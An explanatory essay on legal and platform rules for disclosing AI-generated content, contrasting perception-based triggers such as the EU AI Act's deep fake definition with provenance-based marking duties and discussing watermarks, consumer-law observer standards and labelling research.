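# Disclosing AI involvement: rules based on how content appears and rules based on how it was made

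## Two triggers for disclosure, and four kinds of content

Governments and online platforms increasingly require people to disclose when artificial intelligence (AI) has made or altered a picture, a recording or a piece of writing. Some rules use a *perception-based standard*, which requires disclosure only when people might mistake the content for the real thing. Others use a *provenance-based standard*, which requires disclosure whenever AI produced the content, regardless of how it appears.

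The two triggers can diverge widely, as a flood video and a dragon drawing show. In July 2026 a man in Meishan, in China's Sichuan province, photographed a local park, uploaded the photo to an AI program and asked for a flood. He posted the result as a short video under the park's real location, with streets, cars and houses under water, and told commenters it was the park. Police officers who went there found the water level steady and the grounds undamaged, according to CCTV News' *视频丨AI生成视频拼接虚假场景 这些涉台风信息都是谣言！* (2026), a Chinese state television report on typhoon and flood rumours. In the other example, someone asks an image generator for a dragon and posts the drawing.

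A provenance-based rule covers both the flood and the dragon because AI made both, while a perception-based rule covers only the flood because people know dragons aren't real. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list dragons among the subjects outside the EU's labelling duty for deep fakes, which are AI-made images, sound or video that falsely appear authentic.

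### Trigger, mark and label

The word "label" is ambiguous in everyday use. China's rules apply it both to an on-screen notice and to hidden data in the file, as Rijo (2026) explains for advertising readers in *AI disclosure label*. Three separate terms avoid this ambiguity. A *trigger* is the fact that creates a duty to disclose. A *mark* is a machine-readable signal in or attached to the content that people cannot see unaided. A *label* is a notice that people can see or hear without a tool.

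Content can carry a mark without a label. After flash floods struck Nepal on 26 August 2026, a Facebook account posted two images of a Nepali town, one from before the flooding and one from after. Lead Stories used OpenAI's Verify tool to establish that both were AI-made and carried SynthID, an invisible signal developed by Google (*Fact Check*, 2026). Someone scrolling past without that tool saw what looked like two photographs of a town, with no label to say they were AI-made.

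The trigger for disclosure is also separate from what must be disclosed. In the EU, a deep fake needs a label because it would falsely appear authentic, but the label must disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content. Someone who reads "AI-generated" under a picture therefore cannot tell which standard required the label.

The two most important kinds of mark are metadata and watermarks. *Metadata* is information that travels with a file and describes it, such as the name of the program that made it. The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A *watermark*, such as SynthID, is a signal embedded in the pixels, sound or word choices of an output so that software can detect it. A *classifier* is a program that needs no mark and instead examines the content itself to estimate how likely it is that AI made it.

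The two triggers differ in the evidence available for each. When a video of a village street vanishing under floodwater spread after the Nepal disaster, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that a detection tool rated it 97.2% likely to be AI-generated, and cited visible glitches as further support. *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* (Atkinson) describes another clip, which raised suspicion because a man in it seemed to split into two people. Google's software then settled the question by finding a SynthID watermark in the clip. A watermark is evidence of where a file came from, while a classifier's score is an inference from how the file looks, and may flag real footage or miss AI-generated footage.

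### Who owes the disclosure

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A *deployer* uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Broadly, the provider has to mark what the system produces, and the deployer has to label deep fakes and some published text. Deployers cannot rely on the provider's mark, because people cannot perceive it without a tool.

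In the Commission's examples, an advertising agency that makes a deep fake of a celebrity is a deployer, but its animators are not deployers in their own right. A client who commissioned the advertisement but took no part in deciding how to use AI is not a deployer either. A company that builds an image generator and makes deep fakes with it is both a provider and a deployer. A platform that only hosts other people's uploads is neither a provider nor a deployer.

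Private use is the largest exception. If a family puts AI-made pictures of itself on a Christmas card, the generator's provider must mark the pictures, but the family need not label them. The same goes for a private person who spreads deep fakes on social media. If the man in Meishan had posted his flood in an EU country as a pastime, the Act would not have required him to label it. But if he had regularly earned money from such posts, the Commission would regard the activity as professional and him as a deployer.

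### Four kinds of content

Whether AI made something and whether it deceives are separate questions. Eastwood, in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, quotes an MIT researcher who says that much AI output misleads nobody and that much misleading content is made without AI. Content can therefore be AI-made or not and deceptive or not, which gives four cases. Here, "deceptive" means that viewers would take the content, as presented, for a genuine record of something it does not record. This definition depends only on effect, though Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz, in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, asked whether labels should depend on the intent to deceive or the potential to do so.

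*AI-made and deceptive.* The flooded park in Meishan belongs here, as do the before-and-after images from Nepal.

The dragon is a clear example of content that is *AI-made and not deceptive*. The Commission gives another example, an AI-generated advertisement in which mice argue in human language about the best type of cheese.

*Deceptive without AI.* In the summer of 2026, social media users shared a video that seemed to show the bodies of drowned women, first as footage of floods in the Indian state of Assam and a month later as footage from Nepal. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to an Instagram account that had published it on 3 July, before either flood. The women were alive and posing, and a later clip from the same account shows one of them having her hair arranged in the water. Putting a false caption on old footage can mislead people in the same way and takes less effort.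 In Shanghai, a social media user downloaded someone else's rainstorm video of 18 July, re-edited it and posted it as a new flood in the city's Yangpu district.

Some content meets neither trigger, such as the security-camera footage of the actual disaster at the Gyirong border crossing, which the Associated Press published on 27 August. The X post that revived the staged video included a still from this footage in one corner, so a single post can mix genuine and false material.

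| Kind of content | Example | Perception-based standard | Provenance-based standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made and deceptive | AI flood in a real park | Covers it | Covers it |
| AI-made and not deceptive | AI-drawn dragon | Leaves it out | Covers it |
| Deceptive without AI | Staged drownings; old storm video with a new date | Misses it | Misses it |
| Neither | Security-camera footage of a real flood | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

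The two standards give different results only for the dragon, and neither covers the staged and recycled videos. Borkotoky (2026), in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake*, reviewed a season of flood checks by the Fact Crescendo fact-checking network and concluded that the fabrications were "not all, or even mostly, machine-made". This is a fact-checker's judgement about one run of disasters, not a count, so it doesn't establish what share of false footage is AI-made in general. It does show that AI disclosure rules can work perfectly and still miss a large part of the false footage. Borkotoky adds that no detection tool would have caught the staged video.

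The gap comes from the wording of the laws, not from the idea of judging by appearance. A rule covering all footage that falsely looks genuine would cover the posed drownings. The EU's definition of a deep fake does not, because it is limited to content that AI generated or manipulated. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has somewhat wider wording. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) explains that the measures the Act lists for the largest platforms include prominently marking "generated or manipulated" images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic. That wording could cover a splice made by hand, but would hardly cover an unaltered old video with a false caption.

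Chinese police took a different approach to the typhoon rumours of August 2026. Officers in Shanghai detained one user for an AI video of a woman supposedly falling from a building in the storm, and another for the recycled Yangpu footage. They treated both cases as fabricating facts and disturbing public order. That kind of offence depends on the content being false, regardless of the tool used to make it.

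Some content does not fit neatly into the four cases. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024), in *In Transparency We Trust?*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, describe a spectrum that runs from raw photographs through light and heavy editing to fully synthetic output. Sekwenz gives examples that are hard to classify, such as a real video with AI subtitles, a corrected voice, a changed background or improved lighting. A provenance-based rule needs a threshold for how much AI use requires disclosure, and a perception-based rule needs a standard for which changes would mislead. Presentation can also move a piece from one case to another even if the content itself stays the same. The posed drownings appeared on Instagram among videos of games and pranks, but caused harm when they were shown with the words "Pray for Nepal".

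### What disclosure is for

Which standard is better depends on what the disclosure should achieve, and lawmakers have had at least four aims in view.

The most familiar aim of disclosure is to prevent deception. The European Commission lists impersonation, misinformation, manipulation and fraud among the risks that the EU's transparency duties should reduce. A perception-based standard suits this aim because it requires a notice where viewers might be misled, but not on obviously unreal content such as a picture of a dragon.

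Another aim is to let people judge a source for themselves. Some people want to know that a machine made something even when nothing about it is false, and a perception-based rule will often not tell them. The Commission describes the marking duty as a way for people to distinguish AI output from other content and verify its origin. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, however, argues that labels should signal whether a change matters to the audience rather than merely describe the technical alteration, which is close to an argument for judging by perception.

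Tracing misuse calls for disclosure based on provenance, and for marks more than labels. A label reading "AI-generated" does little to help an investigator find out which system made a fake. Sekwenz reports that the draft EU code of practice of March 2026 encouraged richer metadata for this purpose, including the AI system and its provider, the time of generation and, for altered content, the type of operation. This information has to be recorded before anyone knows which outputs will do harm, so a duty triggered only by a deceptive result would come too late.

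Protecting creators is another reason to base disclosure on how content was made. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh cite the illustrator Karla Ortiz, who testified to the US Senate about companies training AI on artists' work without consent, credit or payment. An AI-generated picture of a dragon misleads nobody about what is real, but it may compete with an illustrator's picture, and a buyer who prefers human work needs to know which is which. The Commission counts rightsholders and other creators among those who benefit from marking. Marks could also help AI companies keep the output of earlier models out of their training data, which matters because models trained on such output can deteriorate.

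The right wording for a label also depends on its aim. The MIT researcher's team surveyed more than 5,100 people in five countries, giving each person one of nine terms and asking which of 20 kinds of content it fit. People connected "AI generated" with content that AI had made, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with content that might mislead, whether or not AI was involved. If a regulator requires the words "AI generated" to warn people of deception, readers will tend to take the label as a statement about how the content was made.

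### From election advertisements to general laws

Platforms had dealt with synthetic media before the boom in generative AI. Shane and colleagues describe a policy that X had when it was still Twitter, based on three criteria: whether the media was synthetic or manipulated, whether someone had shared it deceptively, and whether it could cause harm.

The first rules specific to advertising concerned elections. By Rijo's account, Google announced on 6 September 2023 that election advertisers would have to disclose synthetic content depicting real people or events, and the policy took effect that November. TikTok launched a label for creators' AI content on 19 September. In late October President Joe Biden issued an executive order that included standards for labelling AI content. Representative Ritchie Torres had meanwhile proposed the AI Disclosure Act of 2023, which would require a disclaimer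 on any AI-generated video, photo, text or audio. Unlike Google's policy, the bill would apply regardless of what the content depicted, so both approaches were present from the start.

Platforms then extended disclosure to ordinary posts and shopping. In February 2024 Google began to require a metadata tag on AI-generated product images in Merchant Center, its service for online shops. In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label, which also appeared on real photographs retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. Photographers complained, and on 1 July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". YouTube's disclosure rule, mandatory since 21 May 2025 according to Rijo, covers *realistic* synthetic content, so it is closer to a rule based on how content appears.

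Binding law followed, and although the EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, its transparency duties did not apply for another two years, so China's requirements took effect first. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued measures in March 2025 that have required both visible notices and metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video since 1 September 2025. India's government proposed in October 2025 that labels cover at least 10% of a visual's surface, and issued its final rules in February 2026. Rijo reports that by November 2026 labels were mandatory for at least some advertising in the EU, India, China and New York.

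The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026, according to its *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*, and its guidelines on 20 July. The duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out one grace period, which gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to begin marking. Deployers had no extension for labels, although content from before 2 August does not need a label.

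## Rules that ask how content would appear to an observer

The EU's labelling duty for deep fakes applies only if someone would mistake the content for real, so a company has to decide whose perception counts. Advertising regulators faced the same problem long before generative AI, because every advertisement has some readers who see through it and others who will believe almost anything. For chatbots, EU lawmakers adopted consumer law's standard of a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, but the European Commission does not apply that standard to deep fakes.

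### The reasonable consumer and the average consumer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive trade practices. In a letter to a congressional committee, it set out a test for deception based on its past cases (FTC, 1983). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is important enough to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was misled.

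The word "reasonable" protects advertisers from liability for far-fetched readings of their words. The FTC quotes its own 1963 decision, in which it reasoned that an American baker who sells "Danish pastry" does not deceive the few people who may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, because a practice that misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" counts as deceptive. When sellers aim at a particular group, the agency asks how an ordinary member of that group would react. It considers the hopes of dying patients when it judges a cure advertised to the terminally ill, and what doctors know when it judges a prescription drug advertised to doctors.

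For implied claims, the agency sometimes wants outside evidence, such as surveys, expert opinion or consumer testimony. One case in the FTC letter, *Leonard Porter*, resembles the problem of unlabelled AI images. The complaint alleged that buyers took unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska for the handmade work of Alaska Natives. The agency dismissed it because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this, and it refused to infer the assumption from the goods alone. It is similarly uncertain whether people who see an unlabelled picture on a website assume that a camera took it.

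Later, the FTC (2016) published a policy on advertisements formatted to look like non-commercial content. Like a deep fake, such an advertisement can mislead its audience about what it is, even if every statement in it is accurate.

The European counterpart is the average consumer, a standard the EU's Court of Justice introduced in a 1998 judgment. The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) later adopted this standard, describing the consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", with allowance for social, cultural and linguistic factors. If a trader targets a group such as children, courts consider the average member of that group. They do the same when a practice would distort the behaviour only of people especially susceptible because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee this. Advertisers may still make ordinary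 exaggerated claims that are not meant literally.

The directive's preamble also specifies that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". National courts use their own judgement to determine the average consumer's typical reaction. They may look at surveys, but the percentage of people confused does not decide the case.

In 2024 the Court of Justice answered an Italian court's question about whether the average consumer should reflect what researchers know about irrational choices. An Italian bank, Compass Banca, had given customers an insurance contract to sign together with their loan, and the competition authority fined it €4.7 million, arguing that customers took the two for a single offer. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the Court's answer a cautious adaptation. Courts may now take cognitive biases into account, but the evidence must still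 establish that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation. Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to reach different results because the judgment leaves them so much discretion.

Schebesta and Purnhagen, in *Island or Ocean*, searched EU legislation for the phrase "average consumer" and found that only the 2005 directive had produced significant case law. An AI rule that borrows the average consumer as its standard would therefore draw mostly on disputes about selling things.

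### When a chatbot is obviously a chatbot

Article 50(1) of the AI Act applies nearly the same formula to chatbots. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the circumstances and the context of use. In its non-binding Guidelines, the European Commission asks authorities to interpret this standard consistently with that of the average consumer. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

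The provider has to justify not disclosing AI involvement. It first identifies the audience, which includes the people it intends to reach and anyone else it can reasonably foresee reaching. If the public can easily access the system, the audience includes the public, regardless of whom the provider meant to serve. The provider then assesses how informed and attentive the average member of that audience is. The expected level is lower if the likely users include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and it can be higher if the audience is purely professional.

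The provider only then asks whether that person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. Visible mechanical parts or a robotic voice make this more obvious, while a human-sounding voice or a profile picture of a person beside the chat window makes it less so. The European Commission confines the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", because it deprives people of information to which they would otherwise have a right. The Commission also does not accept general awareness of chatbots as sufficient, since people may know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise the one they are using.

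The Commission's examples fit that strictness. Professional developers who use a code-review assistant available only to them have no reason to expect a human, so the provider does not have to notify them. The same applies to computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, if the game makes their nature clear to every player. A helpdesk chatbot needs a notice because customers may think a person wrote its replies. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal also needs one.

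The European Commission does not let providers rely on the exception for obvious AI if the public can use the system and that public includes people to whom its nature is less obvious, such as children or elderly people. The average-person test therefore matters mainly for systems restricted to trained users. In consumer law, where the test originated, the assumption that the average consumer is alert usually favours the trader. The burden on AI providers is still small, because one prominent notice before the first exchange is enough in most cases, with reminders in riskier settings.

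### What makes a deep fake

Article 50(4) obliges deployers to label deep fakes. AI-made or AI-altered content counts as a deep fake only if it resembles an existing subject, such as a person, a place or an event, and if a person would wrongly take it to be "authentic or truthful". This definition does not mention a well-informed and circumspect person. The European Commission breaks the definition into criteria, and content has to meet all of them.

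Resemblance requires a high level of similarity to the subject, but not an identical copy. The deployer compares the subject's distinctive features with what the content shows. The Commission reads "existing" to cover not only real people and places but whatever can plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. A lifelike portrait of a woman who never lived meets that criterion, as does a realistic depiction of a fire in an invented street. The Commission reasons that invented but plausible subjects can be a major source of deception.

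That reading fits the law's purpose better than its wording. It also leaves the resemblance criterion with little effect, because an invented woman has no original to resemble. A court that read "existing" literally could reach a narrower result, and the Guidelines would not bind it.

The last criterion, false appearance, covers authenticity and truthfulness. *Authenticity* concerns where the content came from and how it was made, including whether real people were involved and did what it shows. *Truthfulness* concerns whether what it shows is factually correct. The definition joins the two with "or", so content that falsely appears to be either one meets the criterion. Deployers must look at the content as a whole, including its message, the place where it will appear and what the audience there expects. Photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deep fake but is not decisive.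 Deployers must label content that would fool people even if they never meant to fool anyone.

The European Commission differs most clearly from consumer law on whom the content must fool. It tells deployers to consider the mix of people they can expect in their audience, not an average person. If that mix includes children, elderly people or others who know little about AI, it may be enough for the content to fool them. The 2005 directive also protects vulnerable groups, but courts applying it still ask about the average member of the group. The FTC disregards some unusual misunderstandings, such as a customer's belief that Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Under the Commission's approach, a company that publishes an AI video cannot so easily disregard a foreseeable viewer who knows little about AI.

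The duty covers only the audience the deployer plans to reach. A company that shows a video only to paying subscribers or in a staff newsletter does not have to assume that the whole public will see it, or allow for strangers who might pass it on.

### The Commission's examples, from the sphinx to the film star

The European Commission places an AI-generated sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower outside the definition, even though the tower exists and a good generator could render the scene in photographic detail. The Commission considers the subject before the audience. It treats creatures unknown to biology and events that defy physics as unrealistic, and therefore outside the duty, if they have no potential to mislead. If the test depended only on the most credulous foreseeable viewer, the picture would be hard to exclude, because a small child might believe it. The arguing mice in the cheese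 advertisement are excluded for the same reason as the sphinx, since real mice don't debate cheese in human language.

The European Commission treats an image on a package or in an advertisement as a deep fake if AI makes the product look more appealing than it is and the image can mislead shoppers about the real product. The required "AI-generated" label doesn't correct the false impression, because shoppers who know that AI made the image still don't know what the product really looks like. A food stylist who creates the same impression with a brush and good lighting doesn't have to add an AI label, although the general law on misleading advertising applies to both images.

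An advertisement showing a real car on an AI-generated background falls outside the definition if it is unlikely to mislead people about the car's appearance, characteristics or use. A generated coast road at sunset is presumably harmless. A generated riverbed that the car could never cross would be likely to mislead people about what the car can do, even though the AI had not altered the car.

In fictional films, the European Commission does not treat AI backgrounds, special effects or routine post-production as deep fakes, but it does treat AI-made actors, digital replicas of living or dead actors, and the de-ageing of real ones as likely deep fakes. Viewers who know the story is invented may still assume that the actor on the screen gave the performance, so a film can falsely appear authentic without making any factual claim. Such a film qualifies for a lighter form of disclosure that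 does not spoil the viewing. In audiobooks, an AI voice for a fictional character isn't a deep fake if it does not deceive listeners about who is narrating.

Whether content counts as a deep fake therefore depends largely on what its audience expects in that setting. Staff who watch a realistic avatar of their chief executive praise the year's results expect the real person, so the European Commission lists that video as a deep fake. It lists a science programme that shows glaciers shrinking behind the presenter as outside the definition, because viewers understand that they are watching an illustration.

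### Appearance tests that do not depend on AI

A rule can keep nearly all of this test without referring to AI. The marking measure in Article 35(1)(k) of the EU's Digital Services Act does this for the largest platforms and search engines, which must reduce the risks their services create for society. As the European Commission points out, the measure covers content that falsely appears authentic or truthful, whatever tool produced it.

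Under the Digital Services Act, the platform judges how content appears, whereas Article 50(4) of the AI Act leaves this to the deployer, who has to predict before publishing how an audience will react. The platform can have better evidence because it deals with the item once it is online, with its caption and perhaps comments from people who believed it. However, the Digital Services Act offers marking as one of several ways to reduce risk, which is weaker than a duty to label each item. Deployers can also use a platform's labelling tool to meet their own duty under the AI Act, as long as the label clearly discloses that the content comes from AI.

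The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies an appearance test to faked intimate images. It criminalises publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent under certain conditions, including "digital forgeries". These are intimate depictions created or altered by software, AI or any other technological means that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after the criminal provisions, according to AI Law Wiki's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

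Congress understandably chose a ban rather than a label, because a caption reading "AI-generated" under a fake nude picture would do little for the woman in it. The definition leaves it unclear whether such a caption could help the person who posted the picture. A defendant might argue that a picture with a large label across it, "viewed as a whole", is easy to distinguish from a real one. An obviously crude fake falls outside the definition of a forgery for the same reason, however much it humiliates its subject. That is an odd place to draw the line when the harm doesn't depend on viewers believing the picture is real.

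YouTube and TikTok ask creators to disclose AI content that is "realistic". When YouTube announced its rule in March 2024, it said the word covered content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. TikTok's 2023 rule applied the word to images, audio and video. The wording is close to the EU's deep fake test and avoids its legal vocabulary, but it is much less helpful in borderline cases. "A viewer" could be a teenager who edits videos every day or someone who has never heard of image generators, so a creator who is unsure has to guess which one the platform means.

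| Rule | Whose reaction counts | What decides the case | Must AI be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deception policy | A reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of the targeted group | Likely to mislead on a point that matters | No |
| EU unfair commercial practices | The average consumer, or the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group | Likely to distort a buying decision | No |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | The average member of the foreseeable audience | Notice is due unless the AI is obvious | Yes |
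| AI Act, Article 50(4) | The foreseeable audience, including its vulnerable part | Falsely appears authentic or truthful | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 35(1)(k) | "A person", without further description | Falsely appears authentic or truthful | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | A reasonable person | Cannot tell it from an authentic depiction | No, any technological means |

### How well people can tell

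All these rules refer to a hypothetical observer, and a UK experiment gives some idea of how real observers behave. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, recruited 2,870 adults online and showed them all the same article about protests in California, from the academic news site The Conversation. Some saw it with the original press agency photograph, and others with a close imitation made with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. Each picture appeared either with or without a line naming its source. After reading, participants chose whether they wanted the site's newsletter, then had to answer yes or no to whether the image was AI-generated.

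| What participants saw | Share who answered that the image was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph with agency credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image labelled as AI-generated | 51.6% |

Without a source line, people called the real photograph synthetic about as often as they called the synthetic one synthetic. Even with an explicit label beneath the AI image, only about half of those who saw it believed the image was synthetic, though participants in every group spent more than a minute and a half on the page on average. Adena and colleagues note that their result fits Nightingale and Farid's 2022 finding that people struggle to tell photorealistic synthetic faces from real ones and sometimes trust the synthetic ones more.

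For the scene in this experiment, looking at the picture gave people almost no help in deciding whether it was real. The 47.2% figure does not mean that almost half of readers looked at a news photograph and thought it was fake. The question came afterwards, introduced the idea of AI, and offered no "not sure" option, so participants who had barely noticed the picture had to guess. The experiment also used only two pictures of one scene, and a test with still images cannot establish how well people judge video or cloned voices.

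Participants who thought the image was synthetic were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and they rated the site's quality lower, even when the photograph was genuine. Adena and colleagues assigned pictures and labels at random but could not assign beliefs, and readers who already distrusted the site may have been quicker to call its picture fake. The researchers therefore ran a further analysis that relied only on the change in belief produced by the randomly assigned label. It supported the drop in perceived quality, but its estimate for the newsletter was too imprecise to be conclusive.

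### Does the standard move?

Critics can object that what a perception-based rule requires changes even when nobody amends it. The duty to label grows as generators improve and more of their output passes for real, but it shrinks as audiences learn to expect AI everywhere and less of that output seems authentic to them. If both are true, a company cannot know what the rule requires without knowing how convincing generators are and what audiences expect. If the public became cynical enough, the duty would disappear when fakes were most common.

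The claim that better generators widen the duty holds for some content, and only until plausible fakes become undetectable. The European Commission relies on it for chatbots. It keeps the exception for obvious cases small because people find it increasingly hard to tell whether they are talking to a machine. Video can also still become more convincing. One of the Nepal flood clips aroused suspicion because a man in it seemed to split in two, and each improvement in video generation removes clues of that sort. But a dragon stays outside the duty however realistic it looks, because of its subject. And where people already do no better than chance at spotting a fake, as with the protest photograph, more realism can hardly widen the duty further.

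The owner of a video channel could argue that everybody now knows such channels are full of AI content, so nobody is deceived. The European Commission gives this argument some support in its Guidelines, where it accepts that AI content may not be a deep fake if the audience in a specific setting doesn't expect content to be authentic or truthful.

That argument has several weaknesses under EU law. The Commission's concession covers particular settings, with film production as its example, rather than a general public mood. For chatbots, the Commission has already refused to treat awareness that AI exists as proof that people recognise it, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to pictures. Vulnerable people in the audience may be enough to trigger the duty, and they are likely to be the last to become suspicious. Lastly, suspicion about origin has no bearing on truthfulness, since shoppers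 who assume that every product picture is computer-generated can still form a false idea of the product.

Another problem with the argument is that people can suspect AI without being able to detect it. Participants in the British experiment readily suspected AI, but they suspected the real photograph as much as the fake. Such an audience will reject some fakes, believe others, and reject much genuine footage. The Guidelines do not specify whether an image "falsely appears authentic" to someone who thinks it equally likely to be real or fake. A regulator who decided that it does not would take the label away from people who have no other way to tell real images from fakes.

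A public that doubts every picture would affect the US tests differently. When the FTC judges an advertisement, it considers how familiar the public is with the product, and in cases like *Leonard Porter* it requires proof of what buyers assume. If surveys showed that hardly anyone still assumes a camera took the pictures in advertisements, a complaint based on that assumption would fail. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's test would change less, because "indistinguishable" compares a forgery with an authentic picture, however much the viewer trusts either. People who doubt both equally still cannot tell them apart, so the forgery would still meet the definition. The definition would narrow only if the public became better at spotting fakes.

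How quickly a standard changes also depends on whether its observer is defined by evidence about real people or is a legal construct. If evidence defined the observer, each new survey could change the law, and a deployer would need one before publishing anything. EU lawmakers avoided this by making the average consumer a notional person, whom judges revise gradually, as in the Compass Banca case. Critics have complained for years that this notional person can differ from real consumers. Under Article 50(4), the European Commission wants an intermediate approach, in which deployers realistically describe their audience instead of relying on an average person. They would usually have to do this without data on how members of that audience see AI images.

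Deployers facing that uncertainty also risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with some allowance for smaller companies, according to the European Commission. A company that can't tell whether its picture would fool an elderly viewer can remove most of the risk by adding a short label. An unnecessary label costs far less than a missing one, so cautious companies have reason to label well beyond what the test requires, however public expectations change.

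## Rules that ask how content was made

A provenance-based standard would be easier to follow for a company that can't predict whether an elderly viewer will believe its picture. The company's duty to disclose would depend only on whether AI produced the content, not on who sees it. The company usually knows whether AI was used because it ran the software.

The main example in force is Article 50(2) of the AI Act. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The article does not mention observers or deception, so providers must mark a picture of a dragon just as they must mark a fake picture of a flood. The hard part is deciding how much AI editing turns a person's own photograph or paragraph into AI output.

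### Who has to mark, and what

The duty reaches providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, unless that use is incidental and the provider could not foresee it. Free and open-source systems are not exempt. A company that retrains someone else's generator and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. The company may rely on marks that the original model adds, but the European Commission expects it to show that those marks meet the legal standard.

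The rule covers only audio, images, video and text, but the Commission interprets each category broadly. Virtual reality counts as video, and a generated video with sound needs marks on both the pictures and the soundtrack. The rule also covers content that mixes human and AI material.

The European Commission excludes several kinds of output from the marking duty because they have little to do with telling AI content from other content. These include source code, messages between machines, single words, image captions and playlists of existing songs. Film studios and game developers need to mark only the final output, not drafts that stay inside production. A manufacturer can leave technical output, such as an engineering drawing, unmarked if only a limited group of professionals inside the companies concerned will see it and safeguards keep it there. The Commission allows this because marking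 would do little to help the public trust what it sees. A rule concerned only with how content was made would have no reason for this exception, so the risk of deception affects the scope of the rule even though the rule never mentions it.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark content and to make a detection tool available to people who may come across it. The tool must return an answer they can read. The Act requires this information to reach people no later than their first exposure to the content. Because people cannot see the mark, the Commission defines first exposure as the moment when someone wants to verify an item and opens the detection tool, so people who never check an item learn nothing from its mark.

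*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, gave systems already on the market four extra months to comply with the marking duty. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duty began on 2 August. Generators launched after that date got no extra time.

### Effective, reliable, robust and interoperable

Article 50(2) requires technical solutions with four qualities, which the European Commission defines separately. An *effective* solution detects the provider's own marks, so people can distinguish that provider's output from other content. A *reliable* one does this accurately under normal conditions for everything the system produces. A *robust* one remains accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks. An *interoperable* one works across different companies' systems, so people can check a picture without first guessing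 which generator made it.

A mark, such as OpenAI's text watermark, can be fairly reliable without being robust. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages (a token is a word or part of one), with a target of wrongly flagging 1% of other text, and that the detector catches 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

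Suppose an editor checks 1,000 passages, 50 of which came straight from ChatGPT. The detector would flag about 40 of those 50 and nine or ten of the other 950, so roughly four in five flags would be correct. If users had first changed a quarter of the words in the 50 passages, the detector would catch only eight or nine of them. It would still flag nine or ten of the others, so slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong.

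A watermark with those figures may still be lawful, because providers have to achieve the four qualities only as far as is technically feasible. They may take into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small company cannot use its own lack of engineers as an excuse, but no company has to adopt an experimental technique. The law firm Covington read the Commission's draft guidelines as requiring a combination of techniques, because no single one had all four qualities. The final text allows a single technique if it meets the legal standard.

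The marking duty therefore changes over time, as a perception-based duty does, but it follows the progress of marking technology, which a provider can track more easily than public expectations.

### What the mark need not record

At minimum, the law requires a way to tell whether AI generated or manipulated a piece of content. The European Commission accepts methods that document a file's history, but it doesn't require providers to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed. A positive result may therefore mean that an image shows an invented street, or a real street from which someone used AI to remove a van.

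The mark should not identify the person behind the content. The Commission says the duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created it". Providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection, and they should delete any other personal data once detection is finished. This protects both an anonymous activist who illustrates a pamphlet with AI and a fraudster. An investigator may learn from a mark which company's generator made a fake, but will need other evidence to find the person who used it.

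### Where editing becomes manipulation

Article 50(2) exempts AI systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its semantics (what it conveys). A separate exception covers law enforcement. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. Editing is no longer standard when it makes material changes that affect the content's "meaning, style or intent", and the same factors determine whether an alteration is substantial.

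In this hypothetical example, a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a mayor opening a footbridge, with demonstrators holding placards in the background, and then considers a series of AI edits. The answers below apply the Commission's lists of examples to show where the duty begins.

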